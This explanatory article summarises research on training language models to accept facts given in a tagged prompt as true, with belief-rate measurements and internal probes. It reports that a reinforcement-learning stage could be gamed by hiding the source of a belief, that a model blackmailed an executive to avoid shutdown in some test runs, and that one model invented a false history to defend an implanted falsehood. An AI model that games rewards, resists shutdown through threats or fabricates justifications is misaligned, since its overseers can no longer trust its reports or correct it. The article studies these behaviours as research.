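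A model predicts such a document better if it assumes that the tagged fact is true. With thousands of different facts, the most useful thing to learn is to assume this of any tagged fact. The researchers mixed in some true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, so that the model would otherwise behave as usual. At the learning rate they chose, training did not store the false facts in the weights as true, so the model no longer treats a false fact as true when its tag is deleted.

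The researchers tested the model on facts that were not in the training data. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, in either the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 was 0.09 before this training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts. Adding more documents about the same facts helped less. In a separate experiment with 40 facts, the rate was 0.28 with 100 documents per fact and 0.32 with 500.

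This is the clearest case in which training on a wider range of facts taught the model a more general process. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which makes the test easier, but the trend also held for false claims from two public datasets, where the belief rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. The model also drew inferences from the facts it was given. When the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the founding date and calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023.

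The results were less encouraging for a larger model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it acted on about 90% of unseen facts, but its belief rate was at most 0.2 because it usually mentioned the prompt. It was mostly following the tag as it would an instruction. The smaller model also often attributed facts to the prompt when they were about events after its training data ended. That attribution was accurate, because the model had no other source of information about them.

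### Challenges and internal signs of doubt

The accepted facts withstood counterarguments less well than facts implanted by ordinary SDF. In one test, the researchers told each model twice that reliable sources contradicted the tagged fact. The untrained model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained with prompt-conditioned SDF did so in 47%. Models trained on a single fact kept asserting it more often. The models gave up obvious falsehoods and facts about recent events most readily.

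The internal evidence looks stronger. The researchers used the same tool with which they had examined ordinary SDF, and counted how many of the ten words it ranked highest in the middle layers were words such as "false" or "mistaken". Just after the model had read the tag, the average count was:

| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.013 | 0.010 |

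The trained model thus showed almost no sign of registering the false facts as false. Fitting the tool separately to the trained model gave much the same result, so the training had probably not just broken the tool. However, the signal also weakened for untagged false statements in the system prompt, where the count fell from 1.74 in the untrained model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Learning to accept tagged facts had apparently made the model less sensitive to other falsehoods in the system prompt.

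A model can also show no sign of doubt about a fact without believing it firmly. The model gave up the tagged fact in about half of the conversations despite the low counts, and the count for a given fact was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with whether the model would defend it.

### A reward that trains on the test

Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag. The model received a reward of 1 if it acted on the tagged fact and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the belief rate further, to about the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. The model also still held the fact after two challenges in 55% of conversations, up from 47%.

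The reward is almost the same as the definition of the belief rate. A model can earn it either by believing the fact or by following the tag as before and leaving that out of its reasoning. Before this stage, a phrase like "the provided facts state" showed that the model was only going along with the prompt. This stage penalises such phrases, so their absence afterwards is much weaker evidence of belief. The main tests used different kinds of question from the training, which helps, but a habit of not mentioning the prompt could carry over to those questions.

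Some of the failed attempts show how easily a model can score well on belief without holding it. At a higher learning rate, the model came to write almost no reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. In another version, which required only a minimum length of reasoning, 17% of the responses that earned the reward did not express genuine belief. The researchers warn that the reward makes their behavioural scores harder to trust, so they also examined the model's internal states. Those readings changed little after reinforcement learning, and because they were already near zero before it, they cannot show that the belief became any deeper.

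The researchers also used the method to test whether a model behaves differently when it believes that a situation is real, the question that motivates much of this work. They gave the trained 27-billion-parameter model a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the scenario was real, which is no clear change. It had rarely suspected a test even without the added fact, so there was little suspicion to remove.

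### Why accepting everything is not revision

The tagged definitions taught a model to learn more from one source than from another, but did not train it to work out what else would have to change. PropMEND updates the consequences of a new fact, mostly for relations it was trained on, but does not assess whether the fact should be believed. Prompt-conditioned SDF works on the widest range of new facts by having the model accept them, which is the easiest part of revision to generalise because it is the same for every fact.

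AGM theory applies after someone has decided to accept a claim, so it gives no grounds for objecting to the acceptance itself. Bayes' rule covers that decision too. Suppose the odds against a claim are 1,000 to 1, and a source that is right 99% of the time about yes-or-no questions says it is true. That answer shifts the odds by a factor of 99, which leaves them at about 10 to 1 against. A sensible reader would still doubt the claim but think it much more likely than before.

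The training for prompt-conditioned SDF contained no cases in which doubt was the right response. The documents after a tag always agreed with it, so trusting the tag completely was a sensible way to lower the loss. The rule the model learned is general, because it also applies to facts the model has never seen. But it isn't rational revision, because whether the model accepts a statement depends mainly on where the statement appears. Prior knowledge still has some effect, since the most obvious falsehoods were the hardest to instil.

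The rule works worst when the model meets evidence against a tagged fact. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained in the same way, was given the Apple claim in its tag and told that, according to Apple's own history page, the company began in Cupertino in 1976. The model replied that a 2006 rebranding of the headquarters had confused people, but it had made up the rebranding. It would have reasoned better if it had said that it knew the 1995 date only from its prompt and that the date conflicted with everything else it knew about Apple. The reinforcement learning stage would have given that answer a reward of zero.
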